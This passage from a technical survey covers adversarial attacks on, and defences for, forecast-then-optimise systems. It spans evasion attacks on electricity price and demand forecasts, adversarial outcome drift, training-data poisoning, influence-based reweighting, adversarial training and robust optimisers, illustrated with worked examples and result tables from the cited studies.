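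The PEM plant can also shut down completely, so its scheduling problem includes yes-or-no decisions and is not a linear programme. At a budget of 0.5, the mirror attack changed more than 10% of these decisions and the prediction-focused attack about 7%. Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that such decisions make a plant more vulnerable. The evidence for this is weak, since only one of the four plants has such decisions and it also differs from the others in several ways.

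The time of year made a larger difference. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the network for each month of 2024 and applied the mirror attack to the most flexible version of the illustrative factory. At a budget of 0.5, flexible scheduling still saved money in the summer months, but the savings fell to around zero in winter. They attribute this to solar power, which gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that is hard for the attack to invert. Savings without an attack are also larger in summer. The main results come from November, one of the factory's more vulnerable months.

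### How strong the mirror attack was

The mirror attack is a heuristic that does not maximise regret. Its target is the right one for a factory without efficiency losses, at least if the clean forecast is accurate. With a small budget, the attack cannot reach this target, so it looks for the forecast closest to it in squared distance. This gives equal weight to all hours, including hours when the factory can change its consumption very little. It also penalises changes in the day's mean price, which do not affect the schedule. Kortmann and Cramer expect that better designs could cause larger losses.

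The figure of about 90% is therefore an upper limit on the share of savings this system would keep against an attacker who knows the forecasting model. Most attackers would not know it, and Kortmann and Cramer expect them to do less damage. The study doesn't show whether the system would keep more or less than 90% of the savings against a typical attacker.

The study also does not include a decision-focused model. A network trained on the factory's costs could ignore the price level and learn only the differences between hours, which might make the prediction-focused attack even less effective. Its response to the mirror attack is harder to guess.

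An earlier experiment suggests what an attacker could do without knowing the model. Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, studied a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The simulated attacker sees only the input data and the resulting trades, and trains a neural network to imitate the process that connects them. Because this network is smooth, it also avoids the zero gradients of the real solver. One gradient sign step then pushes the trades towards their historical average. On data from 2019, the attack turned the battery's profits into losses when either of two neural networks forecast the prices. Profits fell more slowly with LASSO, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, but they were also considerably lower without an attack.

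Batteries may also be vulnerable to cruder attacks. In *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, Cramer attacked a battery and a chlorine plant by maximising the change in the price forecast, and the battery in particular lost a considerable amount of money. This may be because batteries lose energy, so a uniform price shift can affect their decisions. Suppose a battery can buy 1 MWh at €50 and later sell 0.9 MWh at €52 per MWh, which would lose €3.20. If both predicted prices are €40 too low, the trade appears to make €0.80, so the battery goes ahead.

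### Other forecasts that feed a later task

In some systems, pushing the whole forecast in one direction is a very effective way to damage the decision. Research on these attacks began with electricity demand forecasts. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) showed that false temperature data could raise or lower these forecasts even if the attacker did not know the model's parameters.

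In a companion study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) traced the effect through to simulated grids. The forecasting model had an average error of only 1.58% on Swiss data, but changes of at most 1°F to the temperature data still moved its forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, when demand was typically between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. In a small test grid, an attacker who knew the network's layout and could change the temperature data by up to 5°F forced the operator to cut off some customers on more than 100 of 122 days. No cuts occurred with clean forecasts.

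Unlike the factory's predicted prices, which affect only the objective, predicted demand sets how much generation the operator has to schedule. If the forecast is too low everywhere, too few generators will be running to meet the real demand.

Even then, the size of the error does not reliably indicate the damage. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated a local grid that restores power in stages after a blackout. They altered a few weather inputs to increase the error in the demand forecasts, then checked whether the restoration plans would work with the actual demand. One of the grid's four sections recovered fully despite the attack. In another, altering four inputs made the second stage fail and left 81% of the demand without power.

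With eight altered inputs, the first stage in that section withstood a 21 kW error, while the second failed with an error of 22 kW out of a total of 2,844 kW. From the second stage on, the model limits how quickly certain generators can change their output, so they couldn't make up the difference. The attack did not account for these limits. One that did might succeed with smaller errors, but Chao and colleagues did not test one.

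In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) designed their attack around the later task of identifying the paths of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model forecasts the weather, and a program called TempestExtremes applies fixed rules to find cyclones in the forecast. Because the program has no usable gradient, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it. They then altered forecasts for ten major storms to produce false paths they had chosen. Their attack produced 75% of the target paths, compared with 22% for an existing method called ALA, and changed the forecasts less than a hundredth as much. Both methods targeted the same paths and used the same neural network, so the result compares their search methods rather than different attack goals.

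The attack was less successful when it had to alter GraphCast's input instead of its forecast. It produced 65% of the target paths, against 4% for ALA, and distant targets were especially difficult. For Hurricane Zeta, it could erase the original path and create a new one about 240 km away, but not one about 750 km away. GraphCast produces 38 forecast steps from only two input steps, and Deng and colleagues suggest that some of the forecasts an attacker would want may be impossible to produce with any permitted change to those two. The mirror attack on electricity prices faces a similar limit, because small changes to the price network's inputs may never produce an inverted profile.

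## Attacks on outcomes and on training data

All the attacks described so far change the inputs of a trained model. Harm can also occur if the true outcomes change after the system has committed to an action, or if someone corrupts the training data. The main study of changed outcomes found that decision-focused models often performed better than two-stage models under these changes. The main study of corrupted training data found decision-focused models hard to attack directly, but corruption computed for a two-stage model often harmed them too.

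### An adversary who moves last

Johnson-Yu and colleagues score an action $x$ by its decision quality $f(x, c)$, where higher is better. For a system that minimises a linear cost, $f(x, c) = -c^\top x$. The system forecasts the outcome and acts. An imaginary adversary who knows both the action and the true outcome $c$ then chooses the most harmful drift,

$$e^\star(x, c) = \arg\min_{\|e\| \le r} f(x, c + e),$$

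where $r$ is the drift budget, measured in the Euclidean norm.

*Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a short earlier account of the work, says that outcomes can be noisy because training data are sparse, data collection is biased, or conditions change between training and use. Some systems also face real opponents or customers who watch what the system does and respond. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) points out that most decision-focused training ignores such responses.

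With a linear cost, the worst drift has an exact formula. The adversary raises each cost in proportion to how much of that option the action uses, and the operator pays

$$c^\top x + r\|x\|.$$

A tester can compute this without gradients or further calls to the solver. In the two-route system, every action uses exactly one route, so the adversary adds $r$ to the cost of the route the system picked.

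The adversary always tries to harm the decision, even against a two-stage model trained on squared error. Johnson-Yu and colleagues considered training the two-stage model against an adversary that tries to increase squared error instead. They rejected this because it would separate training from the decision the forecast serves, and because the model would later face drift that harms decisions.

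Training against such an adversary would also teach the model very little. The adversary would always push the outcome directly away from the forecast, so the squared error would become $(\|\hat{c} - c\| + r)^2$. This is lowest when the forecast equals the original outcome, so a model flexible enough to fit every example would learn the same forecasts as in ordinary two-stage training.

### Robust training for both kinds of model

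Robust two-stage training minimises the squared distance between the forecast and the drifted outcome,

$$\min_m \sum_i \| m(z_i) - (c_i + e_i^\star) \|^2,$$

and robust decision-focused training maximises the quality of the decision under the drifted outcome,

$$\max_m \sum_i f\big(x^\star(m(z_i)),\ c_i + e_i^\star\big).$$

In both, $e_i^\star$ is the drift that most harms the action that the current model leads to on example $i$, so it changes with the model.

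These are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies after seeing it. The learner and the adversary have exactly opposite objectives in robust decision-focused training, but not in robust two-stage training, where the learner minimises squared error and the adversary aims for a bad decision.

At each training step, the program makes a forecast, solves the decision problem, searches for the worst drift and then updates the model. The search uses projected gradient descent from several starting points, without solving the decision problem again, because the action is already fixed. Both robust methods are still slower than their ordinary versions.

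### When it helps to expect drift

Suppose a hospital orders as many beds as it forecasts it will need. It forecasts 100, but demand can then drift by up to 6 in either direction. The table compares ordering 100 beds with ordering 102 under two loss functions. The symmetric loss is the squared gap between beds and demand. The asymmetric loss multiplies that squared gap by 4 if there are too few beds.

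| Loss function | Beds ordered | Loss if demand is 94 | Loss if demand is 100 | Loss if demand is 106 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 100 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Symmetric | 102 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Asymmetric | 100 | 36 | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Asymmetric | 102 | 64 | 4 | 64 | 64 |

With the symmetric loss, the hospital's best order is the expected 100, because a higher or lower order would allow a larger gap between order and demand. With the asymmetric loss, ordering two extra beds more than halves the worst loss, but causes a loss of 4 if demand is as expected. Any more beds would make a surplus the worst case. Johnson-Yu and colleagues use a similar pair of examples, except that their asymmetric function penalises overestimates, so the best forecast is below the expected outcome.

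Their Theorem 1 shows more generally that expecting drift can help only if the direction of the drift matters. If the action that is best for the expected outcome has a worse worst case than some other forecast would lead to, then the adversary's best replies to that action cannot be all the full-size drifts, in every direction.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that decision quality is quasiconvex in the outcome. For a single uncertain quantity, this means that the quality at any value between two others is never higher than the better of the qualities at those two. If upward and downward drift both give the worst possible quality, then no drift must give it too. The assumption rules out the symmetric hospital example, where the middle value is best.

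Without the assumption, the theorem's conclusion can fail. For example, a specialised ward might be worth 10 if demand is as expected and 0 if demand shifts by the full budget in either direction, while a flexible ward is always worth 9. The adversary can harm the specialised ward equally by shifting demand up or down, but a forecast that led the hospital to build the flexible ward would raise the worst case from 0 to 9. The conclusion holds when the loss grows with the distance between action and outcome and the best action equals the forecast, as in the symmetric example.

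Expecting drift also does not necessarily help, even when the drift has a preferred direction. In the two-route system, the adversary's best reply is to raise the cost of the chosen route, but either route would rise by the same $r$, so A remains the better choice. The choice can change if the actions differ in size. The cost of a path of nine roads can rise by $3r$, and that of a path of four roads by $2r$. If the first costs 30 and the second 31, the first is better without drift, but at $r = 2$ their worst costs are 36 and 35, so the second is better.

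### Why robust decision-focused training comes out ahead

To compare the two robust methods, Johnson-Yu and colleagues define regret under drift as

$$\text{Reg}(\hat{c}, c; r) = f(x^\star(c), c) - \min_{\|e\| \le r} f(x^\star(\hat{c}), c + e).$$

Unlike ordinary regret, this compares the drifted result with the best result possible before the drift. Some of it may be unavoidable. In the asymmetric hospital example, it is 144 for a forecast of 100 and 64 for a forecast of 102, and no forecast can bring it below 64.

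Write $\hat{c}_{RD}$ for the forecast from robust decision-focused training and $\hat{c}_{RT}$ for the one from robust two-stage training. Theorem 2 gives

$$0 \le \text{Reg}(\hat{c}_{RD}, c; r) \le \text{Reg}(\hat{c}_{RT}, c; r) \le 2L\|\hat{c}_{RT} - c\| + Lr,$$

where $L$ limits how much decision quality can change when the outcome moves by one unit.

The middle inequality follows from the definitions alone. Robust decision-focused training picks the forecast with the best worst case, and $\hat{c}_{RT}$ is one of the forecasts it could have picked. By the same argument, its worst case is at least as good as that of any other training method, even a random guess, so the inequality shows nothing specific to squared error.

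The argument also depends on the model being fully expressive, meaning it can choose its forecast for each example separately. A real model shares its parameters across examples, so improving the worst case on one may harm another. If gradient descent found the best parameters, which it may not, robust decision-focused training would still have the best average worst case on the training set, but not necessarily on each example or on new data.

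Johnson-Yu and colleagues also claim, correctly, that the gap between the methods can be strict, but their proof is flawed. It assumes that robust two-stage training always forecasts the expected outcome because any other forecast would increase the error. In the asymmetric hospital example, the adversary responds to a forecast of 100 by raising demand to 106, for a squared error of 36. The adversary also raises demand to 106 if the forecast is 101, but the squared error is then only 25. The error keeps falling until the forecast is just under 102, so robust two-stage training leads to practically the same order as robust decision-focused training.

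A choice between two crops does produce a gap. Let $c$ be the season's rainfall relative to normal, with an expected value of 0 and a drift budget of 1. Crop A earns $10 - 4c$ and crop B earns $9 + c$, so the farmer plants A for any forecast below 0.2.

- If the farmer plants A, the worst drift is extra rain, and A earns 6. The squared error is $(1 - \hat{c})^2$, which falls to 0.64 as the forecast approaches 0.2.
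- If the farmer plants B, the worst drift is a drought, and B earns 8. The squared error is $(1 + \hat{c})^2$, which is at least 1.44.

Robust two-stage training therefore leads to A, because that allows a smaller error, and robust decision-focused training leads to B.

### Results on four decision problems

Johnson-Yu and colleagues compared ordinary and robust versions of both methods on four problems, with 30 random seeds each. The models were not fully expressive, and the decision problems did not all satisfy the assumptions of the theorems.

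| Problem | Their classification | Result under drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering hospital beds | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods |
| Picking the most useful of several resources | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods |
| Dividing money between stocks | Symmetric | The robust methods beat the ordinary ones |
| Choosing websites for advertisements | Symmetric | All four methods performed about equally, with a slight lead for decision-focused training |

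The decision-focused models had larger prediction errors on all four problems. On the two asymmetric problems, even ordinary decision-focused training, which included no drift, clearly beat robust two-stage training.

The bed problem suggests why. Its quality function is about 0.93 when supply matches demand. By the published formula, three beds too many lower it to about 0.90, and three too few lower it to about 0.33. The decision-focused models learned to overestimate demand. A model that cannot predict demand exactly needs extra beds to cover its errors, and those beds also protect against drift. If the forecast is otherwise exact and demand can drift by 3, ordering two extra beds raises the worst-case quality from 0.33 to 0.86.

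Robust training significantly improved on ordinary decision-focused training at drift budgets of 3, 4 and 5. Robust decision-focused training also beat its two-stage counterpart for most combinations of training and test budgets, but it could do worse when the training budget was much larger than the drift that occurred.

The resource problem is weaker evidence of robustness. The system picks a single resource and receives its utility, so the worst drift lowers every model's utility by exactly $r$, whichever resource it picks. The decision-focused models' lead under drift must therefore be the lead they already had without it, which comes from the mismatch between a linear model and a cubic relationship in the data. Robust training reduced the variation between runs on this problem, but it can't have done so by hedging against drift, because no choice of resource reduces the loss.

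Johnson-Yu and colleagues class the stock portfolio as symmetric and did not expect robust training to help with it. They attribute the improvement it brought to the limits of the model. The formula for linear drift offers a simpler explanation. The investor's return is linear in the stock prices, and the worst drift reduces it by $r\|x\|$. This loss is $r$ if all the money is in one stock and $r/2$ if it is spread evenly over four. Expecting drift therefore favours diversification, so the direction of the drift matters here and the problem is not symmetric in the sense of Theorem 1.

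### Why this does not settle robustness to altered inputs

In a drift test, the adversary changes the outcome after the forecast and the action are fixed, so the model's sensitivity to its inputs makes no difference. In an evasion attack, such as those Farhat ran, the outcome stays the same and the attacker exploits that sensitivity.

Two of the route models described earlier give the same forecasts on the clean input, so they lose the same amount to any drift. However, the input must be altered twice as much to change one model's decision as to change the other's.

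The cushion in the bed problem gives some protection against altered inputs, but how much depends on the model. If an attacker lowers each model's forecast by 6 beds, a model that forecast 100 produces an order of 94 and a loss of 144 under the asymmetric loss in the table, while one that forecast 102 produces an order of 96 and a loss of 64. If the second model is twice as sensitive to its inputs, the same attack lowers its forecast by 12, to 90, and the loss is 400.

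When the loss depends only on the gap between supply and demand, a forecast that is 6 too low does as much harm as demand that is 6 too high. A tester can then reuse the drift results, but first has to find out how far an attacker within the input budget can move the forecast. In many other problems, such as choosing routes, forecast errors can't be converted into outcome changes this way.

### Poisoning the training data

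An attacker can also pursue either aim by altering training data. Suppose a simple model forecasts each route's cost as its average over 100 past records, which is 10 for A and 12 for B. The attacker can alter 30 of the records, changing each cost by up to 3.5. Raising both costs in those records raises both averages by 1.05, and the system still picks A. Raising A's costs and lowering B's gives averages of 11.05 and 10.95, so the system picks B from then on. Both alterations cause the same squared error in the forecasts, but only the second harms the decision.

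Mandi, Kotary and colleagues treat poisoning as the clearer threat to decision-focused models in their survey. They argue that evasion attacks do not transfer easily to these models because they were designed for classifiers with a finite set of outputs. This objection is weak for linear programmes, whose solutions can be chosen from a finite set of corners.

Kinsey, Tuck and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, were the first to study poisoning of both kinds of model. Their attacker adds a small change $\delta_i$ to the features of every training record, within fixed limits, and wants the trained system to make a bad decision on a chosen target input $z_t$ with outcome $c_t$:

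$$\min_{\delta} \ f\big(x^\star(m_{w^\star}(z_t)),\ c_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w L\big(\{(z_i + \delta_i,\ c_i)\},\ w\big).$$

Here $w$ are the model's parameters and $L$ is its training loss. The problem has two levels because the attacker has to predict the result of training, which is itself an optimisation. The decision problem is a further optimisation nested inside it.

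To follow a gradient, the attacker needs to know how the finished model depends on the altered records:

$$\frac{df}{d\delta} = \frac{df}{dx^\star} \cdot \frac{dx^\star}{d\hat{c}} \cdot \frac{d\hat{c}}{dw^\star} \cdot \frac{dw^\star}{d\delta}.$$

Differentiating the KKT conditions gives the second factor. For the last one, Kinsey and colleagues differentiate through the training run itself. Each step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, is $w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_w L(w_{t-1}, \delta)$, so

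$$\frac{dw_t}{d\delta} = \left(I - \eta \nabla^2_{ww} L\right) \frac{dw_{t-1}}{d\delta} - \eta \nabla^2_{w\delta} L.$$

The first term carries forward the altered data's effect on earlier steps, and the second adds the data's direct effect on the current step. Repeating this calculation to the end of training gives the gradient, often called a meta-gradient. The attacker then adjusts $\delta$, clips it to the limits and trains a new model from scratch to find the next gradient.

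A decision-focused model's training loss contains the solver, so its gradient includes $dx^\star/d\hat{c}$ for every training record. The meta-gradient requires differentiating this derivative again. Kinsey and colleagues found that this was very slow and that small numerical errors built up, so gradients often exploded or vanished.

### Which poisoning attacks worked

They also attacked a "simple joint" model, a neural network that outputs the decision without a forecast or a solver. For this model they used MetaPoison, an attack that works well against image classifiers. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps at a time and averages the gradients over several partly trained models.

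The experiments covered three decision problems, two of them with real data:

- The synthetic problem had a quadratic objective, a varying number of constraints, and 250 or 750 training records.
- In the portfolio problem, the model predicted the returns of 50 large American companies' shares, and how those returns move together, over 500 time steps. Kinsey and colleagues altered the raw prices, because both the features and the outcomes are computed from them.
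- In the matching problem, the model predicted citations between scientific papers from their keywords, and the system paired papers accordingly. The data came from 27 groups of papers, with 50 on each side.

MetaPoison barely harmed the simple joint model, and its alterations had no consistent effect on the other two. The attack on the two-stage model was much more effective. The same altered data often harmed the decision-focused model too, though less consistently on the portfolio problem. Since both kinds of model learn from the same records, a change that distorts the relationship between features and outcomes can harm both.

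Direct attacks on the decision-focused model sometimes worked well on the synthetic data, but they were unreliable. On the portfolio and matching problems, they did more damage on average than attacks on the two-stage model. Kinsey and colleagues think this is mostly because the decision-focused model started with better scores and so could lose more. Without an attack, its portfolio scores were between −0.005 and −0.094, compared with −0.32 to −0.65 for the two-stage model. Its matching scores were 2.65 to 4.59, compared with 2.37 to 2.90.

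Larger budgets often led to weaker attacks, so the search must have missed stronger ones. The results show that poisoning can work, but the failed attacks are poor evidence that decision-focused models resist it. The portfolio and synthetic results are also averages over only five random seeds. A tester can instead poison a two-stage model trained on the same data, which takes less computation than attacking a decision-focused model directly and may reveal the same weakness.

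A model that outputs decisions directly can also fail by breaking constraints. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned the training data of three networks that choose the output of power stations. The attack increased squared error and made the decisions of all three networks more expensive. Two of the networks also broke the physical limits of the grid, with average violations of about 30 and 33. The third had no violations because it maps every output to a permitted decision. A solver with fixed constraints gives the same protection. However, the attacker in this study was very powerful and could change each recorded demand by up to 75%.

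### Tracing bad decisions to individual records

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, offer a way to estimate which records harm the decisions when an operator suspects that some are corrupt. The method applies to linear programmes and requires a small set of records that the operator knows to be clean.

A reduced cost is the predicted increase in cost from moving away from the chosen corner along one of its edges. In the two-route system, the edge from A to B is $d = (-1, 1)$, and the reduced cost is B's predicted cost minus A's. The decision changes when it falls below zero. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record counted slightly more. Combining the two gives the effect of record $j$ on the safety margin of a decision at a clean input $z_v$. For a linear model trained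 on squared error, the result is

$$\text{RCIF} = -\left(d^\top r_j\right)\left(z_v^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} z_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the forecast minus the recorded cost and $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the average of $z_i z_i^\top$ over the training records. The second bracket measures how closely the record's features align with those of the clean input.

Suppose the model forecasts 10.2 and 12.2 and the second bracket equals 1. A record with costs of 14 and 9 has $r_j = (-3.8,\ 3.2)$ and a score of −7, so giving it more weight would shrink A's lead. A record with costs of 60.2 and 62.2 is much further from the forecast, but its score is zero because its two errors are equal.

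Zhang and colleagues average these scores over the clean records, reversing the sign where the current decision is wrong, since a smaller margin is then an improvement. Records with low scores get less weight, and the program trains the model again, usually for five rounds. It solves the decision problem only for the clean records and does not need to differentiate through the solver.

The first experiment added random noise to 20% of 400 training records for a shortest-path problem, with 100 clean records available. Regret was 1.003 without reweighting, 0.944 with it and 0.851 for a model trained on uncorrupted data, so reweighting removed 39% of the regret caused by the noise. A version that used SPO+ in place of reduced costs removed 30%. On random linear programmes, reweighting removed about 15%. With a small neural network, one round of reweighting helped, but repeated rounds made the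 model worse than it was without reweighting, probably because errors in the influence estimates built up.

Whether reweighting helps depends on the size of the clean set. In a similar experiment with only five clean records, reweighting raised regret from 0.986 to 1.060. With enough clean records and heavier noise, training on the clean records alone worked better than reweighting.

Zhang and colleagues then compared random noise with shifts aimed at the decision. The targeted shifts moved each corrupted record's costs by 1.5 in the direction that most easily changes its best path. They also tested two standard defences: Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, and trimming, which discards the records that fit worst. They supplied the trimming method with the true share of corrupted records.

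| Training method | Regret with random noise in 20% of records | Regret with targeted shifts in 40% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted data | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| No defence | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Reweighting by reduced cost | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Huber regression | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimming | 0.854 | 0.898 |

Trimming was the best defence against random noise, which produces large, obvious errors, but it more than doubled the damage from the targeted shifts. These shifts changed the best path for every corrupted record but were small compared with the ordinary noise in the data, so trimming discarded clean records as often as corrupted ones. Reweighting undid about a quarter of the damage.

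In another test, each targeted shift was just large enough to change the corrupted record's best decision. None of the defences significantly improved on using no defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that influence methods are limited against such small changes, because a record's score moves in proportion to the size of its corruption. But the model trained on corrupted records had almost the same regret as the one trained on uncorrupted data (1.241 and 1.242 on the shortest-path problem), so there was no damage for the defences to repair. Changing individual records' best decisions is evidently not enough to change the decisions of a model that averages over hundreds of records. An attacker would have to coordinate the changes across records, as Kinsey and colleagues' meta-gradient attack tries to do.

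## Defences and which attack they answer

A defence can keep the forecast accurate under attack, keep the decision close to optimal, or make the optimiser rely less on a forecast that may be wrong. The operator's choice depends on the attack, because even a small change to the forecast can change the decision.

### Training on forecast error under attack

The usual defence against evasion attacks is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model and then adjusts the model to do better on the attacked inputs. To protect the forecast, it minimises the worst squared error that an attacker could cause:

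$$\min_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|m(z_i + \delta_i) - c_i\|^2.$$

This assumes that the attacker alters inputs within a known budget and wants the forecast to be as wrong as possible.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on two kinds of neural network. One predicted Germany's total wind power from maps of forecast wind speeds, and the other predicted the output of individual wind farms from their recent output and local wind forecasts. The attacker could change each wind speed by about 0.5 m/s, which should never change a typical turbine's output by more than 10% of its capacity. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

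| Model | Training | Clean inputs | Random noise | Prediction-focused attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| Wind farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Wind farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

For the Germany model, adversarial training raised the clean error by about a fifth and removed most of the damage from the attack. If every point of error costs the operator the same, the training is worthwhile once attackers alter about 2.5% of inputs. For the wind farm models, it raised the clean error by 0.34 points and reduced the error under attack by only 0.31 points, so by the same measure it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than half of all inputs.

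The difference probably arises because the ordinary Germany model reacted to small changes in wind speed far more strongly than a turbine would. A model can lose this excess sensitivity without losing much accuracy. If the true costs do depend strongly on a reading, the model has to respond to it, and making the model robust will reduce accuracy more.

Heinrich and colleagues trained only on attacks that maximise the error, but also tested attacks that push the forecast towards a chosen shape or into a chosen range. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much accuracy the model lost and how close the attacker came to the goal. The Germany model scored 0.10 or less after ordinary training and at least 0.46 after adversarial training. This is encouraging for factories facing attacks like Kortmann and Cramer's mirror attack, which also aims at a chosen forecast. However, no optimiser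 used the wind forecasts, so the study does not show how much the training would protect decisions.

The regret bound implies that the two-route system's decision is safe if training keeps both forecast errors below 1 under every permitted attack.

Short of that, training may mainly reduce errors that don't change the decision. Suppose it cuts the weight on $z_1$ from 100 to 20 and adds 8.96 to both forecasts, so that the clean forecasts stay at 10.2 and 12.2. With a Euclidean budget of 0.12, the largest mean squared error falls by 95%, from 148.84 to 6.76. But the gap between the routes still depends only on $z_2$, so lowering $z_2$ by just over 0.1 switches the system to route B, as it did before training.

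Training on forecast error works better when most forecast errors make the decision worse. Examples are when regret is half the squared error, or when a demand forecast that is too low everywhere leaves a grid short of power. This training also suits a forecast that several optimisers use.

### Training on decision cost under attack

End-to-end adversarial training, which Xu and colleagues proposed, replaces forecast error with the cost of the decision. Let $C_i(\delta)$ be the cost the operator pays on example $i$ if an attacker alters the input by $\delta$. The objective mixes the clean cost with the worst-case cost:

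$$\min_m \sum_i \left[ (1-\beta)\, C_i(0) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} C_i(\delta_i) \right].$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary decision-focused training, and with $\beta = 1$ the model trains only on attacked inputs. (Xu and colleagues' formula puts its weight on the clean cost instead, but their results make sense only if a weight of 1 means attacked inputs alone.)

In the experiment, a network predicts electricity demand from weather data, and an optimiser schedules generators to meet it. A second optimiser then corrects the schedule for the actual demand, with heavy penalties if it has to cut customers off. The last column below gives the share of inputs that attackers would have to alter, at a budget of 0.03, before the defence gives a lower average cost than ordinary training.

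| What the model minimises | Training budget | Clean cost | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 0.03 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean decision cost | none | 201.6 | 653.6 | 1,792.1 | – |
| Squared error under attack | 0.03 | 437.0 | 653.6 | 1,125.5 | 26% |
| Decision cost under attack | 0.02 | 219.1 | 445.2 | 1,106.1 | 2.5% |
| Decision cost under attack | 0.03 | 239.4 | 448.6 | 1,022.1 | 4.7% |
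| Half clean, half attacked cost | 0.02 | 203.1 | 438.9 | 1,246.7 | 0.3% |
| Half clean, half attacked cost | 0.03 | 227.6 | 556.8 | 1,435.3 | 6.8% |

Training on decision cost gave lower costs than training on squared error, with and without an attack. Both models were trained on attacked inputs with the same training budget of 0.03, so the difference comes from the loss function.

The mixed objective with a training budget of 0.02 seems to offer the best trade-off, since it raised the clean cost by less than 1% and cut the cost at an attack budget of 0.03 by 30%. But the mixed model with the larger training budget did worse in every column, even at 0.03, where it should have had the advantage, so small differences between rows may reflect chance variation between training runs.

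The improvements also held up against the exact mixed-integer search on 15 inputs, so the training did more than make gradient attacks fail.

Xu and colleagues also trained models against changes in the electrical properties of the power lines, which the operator doesn't forecast. A model trained against changes of up to 5% had a cost of 398.8 under the input attack at 0.01, lower than any model in the table, even though it had never trained on attacked inputs. Training on input attacks gave much less protection against changes in the lines. When the line properties changed by up to 15%, models trained on decision cost under input attacks had costs between 3,221 and 3,503, compared with 3,468 for the undefended model. A model trained on both kinds of change, with half the weight on clean data, kept that cost to 508. Its cost was 239.2 on clean data and 977.6 under the input attack at 0.03,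 the latter slightly lower than that of the best input-trained model.

The main drawback is computing time, because with seven attack steps, each model update would require eight passes through the optimiser instead of one. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using each gradient twice, once to improve the attack and once to improve the model, and by making fewer passes over the data. They then solve the same total number of optimisation problems as in ordinary decision-focused training.

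The grid problem has a quadratic objective, which gives the attack usable gradients. A linear objective needs more care, because if the attack fails during training, the defence fails too. In the two-route system, an SPO+ attack that starts from the clean input never changes it, so training would use only clean inputs and give the model no protection. The attack used in training therefore has to pass the same checks as one used in a test.

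### A cautious optimiser

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* changes both the training and the optimiser. It assumes that corrupted features can shift the predicted costs by up to $\lambda$ in any direction, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost:

$$x^R(\hat{c}) = \arg\min_{x \in F}\ \hat{c}^\top x + \lambda \|x\|_*.$$

The penalty has the same form as the loss caused by adversarial label drift. When the shift has a Euclidean limit, the penalty also favours spreading the load over several options.

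Suppose the firm in the two-route example can split its traffic between the routes. The table shows what the penalty does on the clean input and under the decision-focused attack with a budget of 0.12.

| Penalty | Traffic on B, clean input | Clean regret | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| $\lambda = 4$ | 31% | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| $\lambda = 17$ | 46% | 0.92 | 1.02 |

The penalty with $\lambda = 4$ nearly halves the regret under attack, because the attacker can no longer move all the traffic at once. But it also makes the firm send almost a third of its traffic on the wrong route when nobody is attacking, so it lowers average regret only if attackers alter more than about 40% of inputs. Against attack budgets below 0.1, the penalty only adds regret, because the ordinary optimiser would still pick A. If the firm has to use a single route, the penalty is the same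 for both routes and doesn't affect the choice.

The firm would need the larger $\lambda$ to cover every forecast shift that an input budget of 0.12 can cause. Most of that allowance covers changes to $z_1$, which move both forecasts together and do no harm. The method works best when input changes of equal size shift the forecast by roughly equal amounts, but in the two-route model a change to $z_1$ moves the forecast ten times as far as an equal change to $z_2$.

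For training, the paper uses a convex surrogate called SPrO+:

$$\max_{x \in F}\{(c - \hat{c})^\top x - \lambda\|x\|_*\} + \hat{c}^\top x^R(c) + \lambda\|x^R(c)\|_* - c^\top x^R(c),$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0$ it is the same as SPO+, apart from the scale of the forecasts. The paper describes it as tighter than SPO+ in that case, but this would hold only if the maximum covered just the actions that are optimal under the forecast. The convex programme that the paper derives covers all permitted actions.

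The experiment used a flow problem on a network with 10 nodes and 30 links. The models were trained on 100 clean samples, then tested on 100 corrupted copies of those samples, in which each feature was multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 6. Average regret was 10.3 with SPrO+ and 32.5 with SPO+. In a network twice the size, the averages were 7.8 and 28.6, respectively. Doubling $\lambda$ narrowed the gap, but SPrO+ still did better on all 100 copies.

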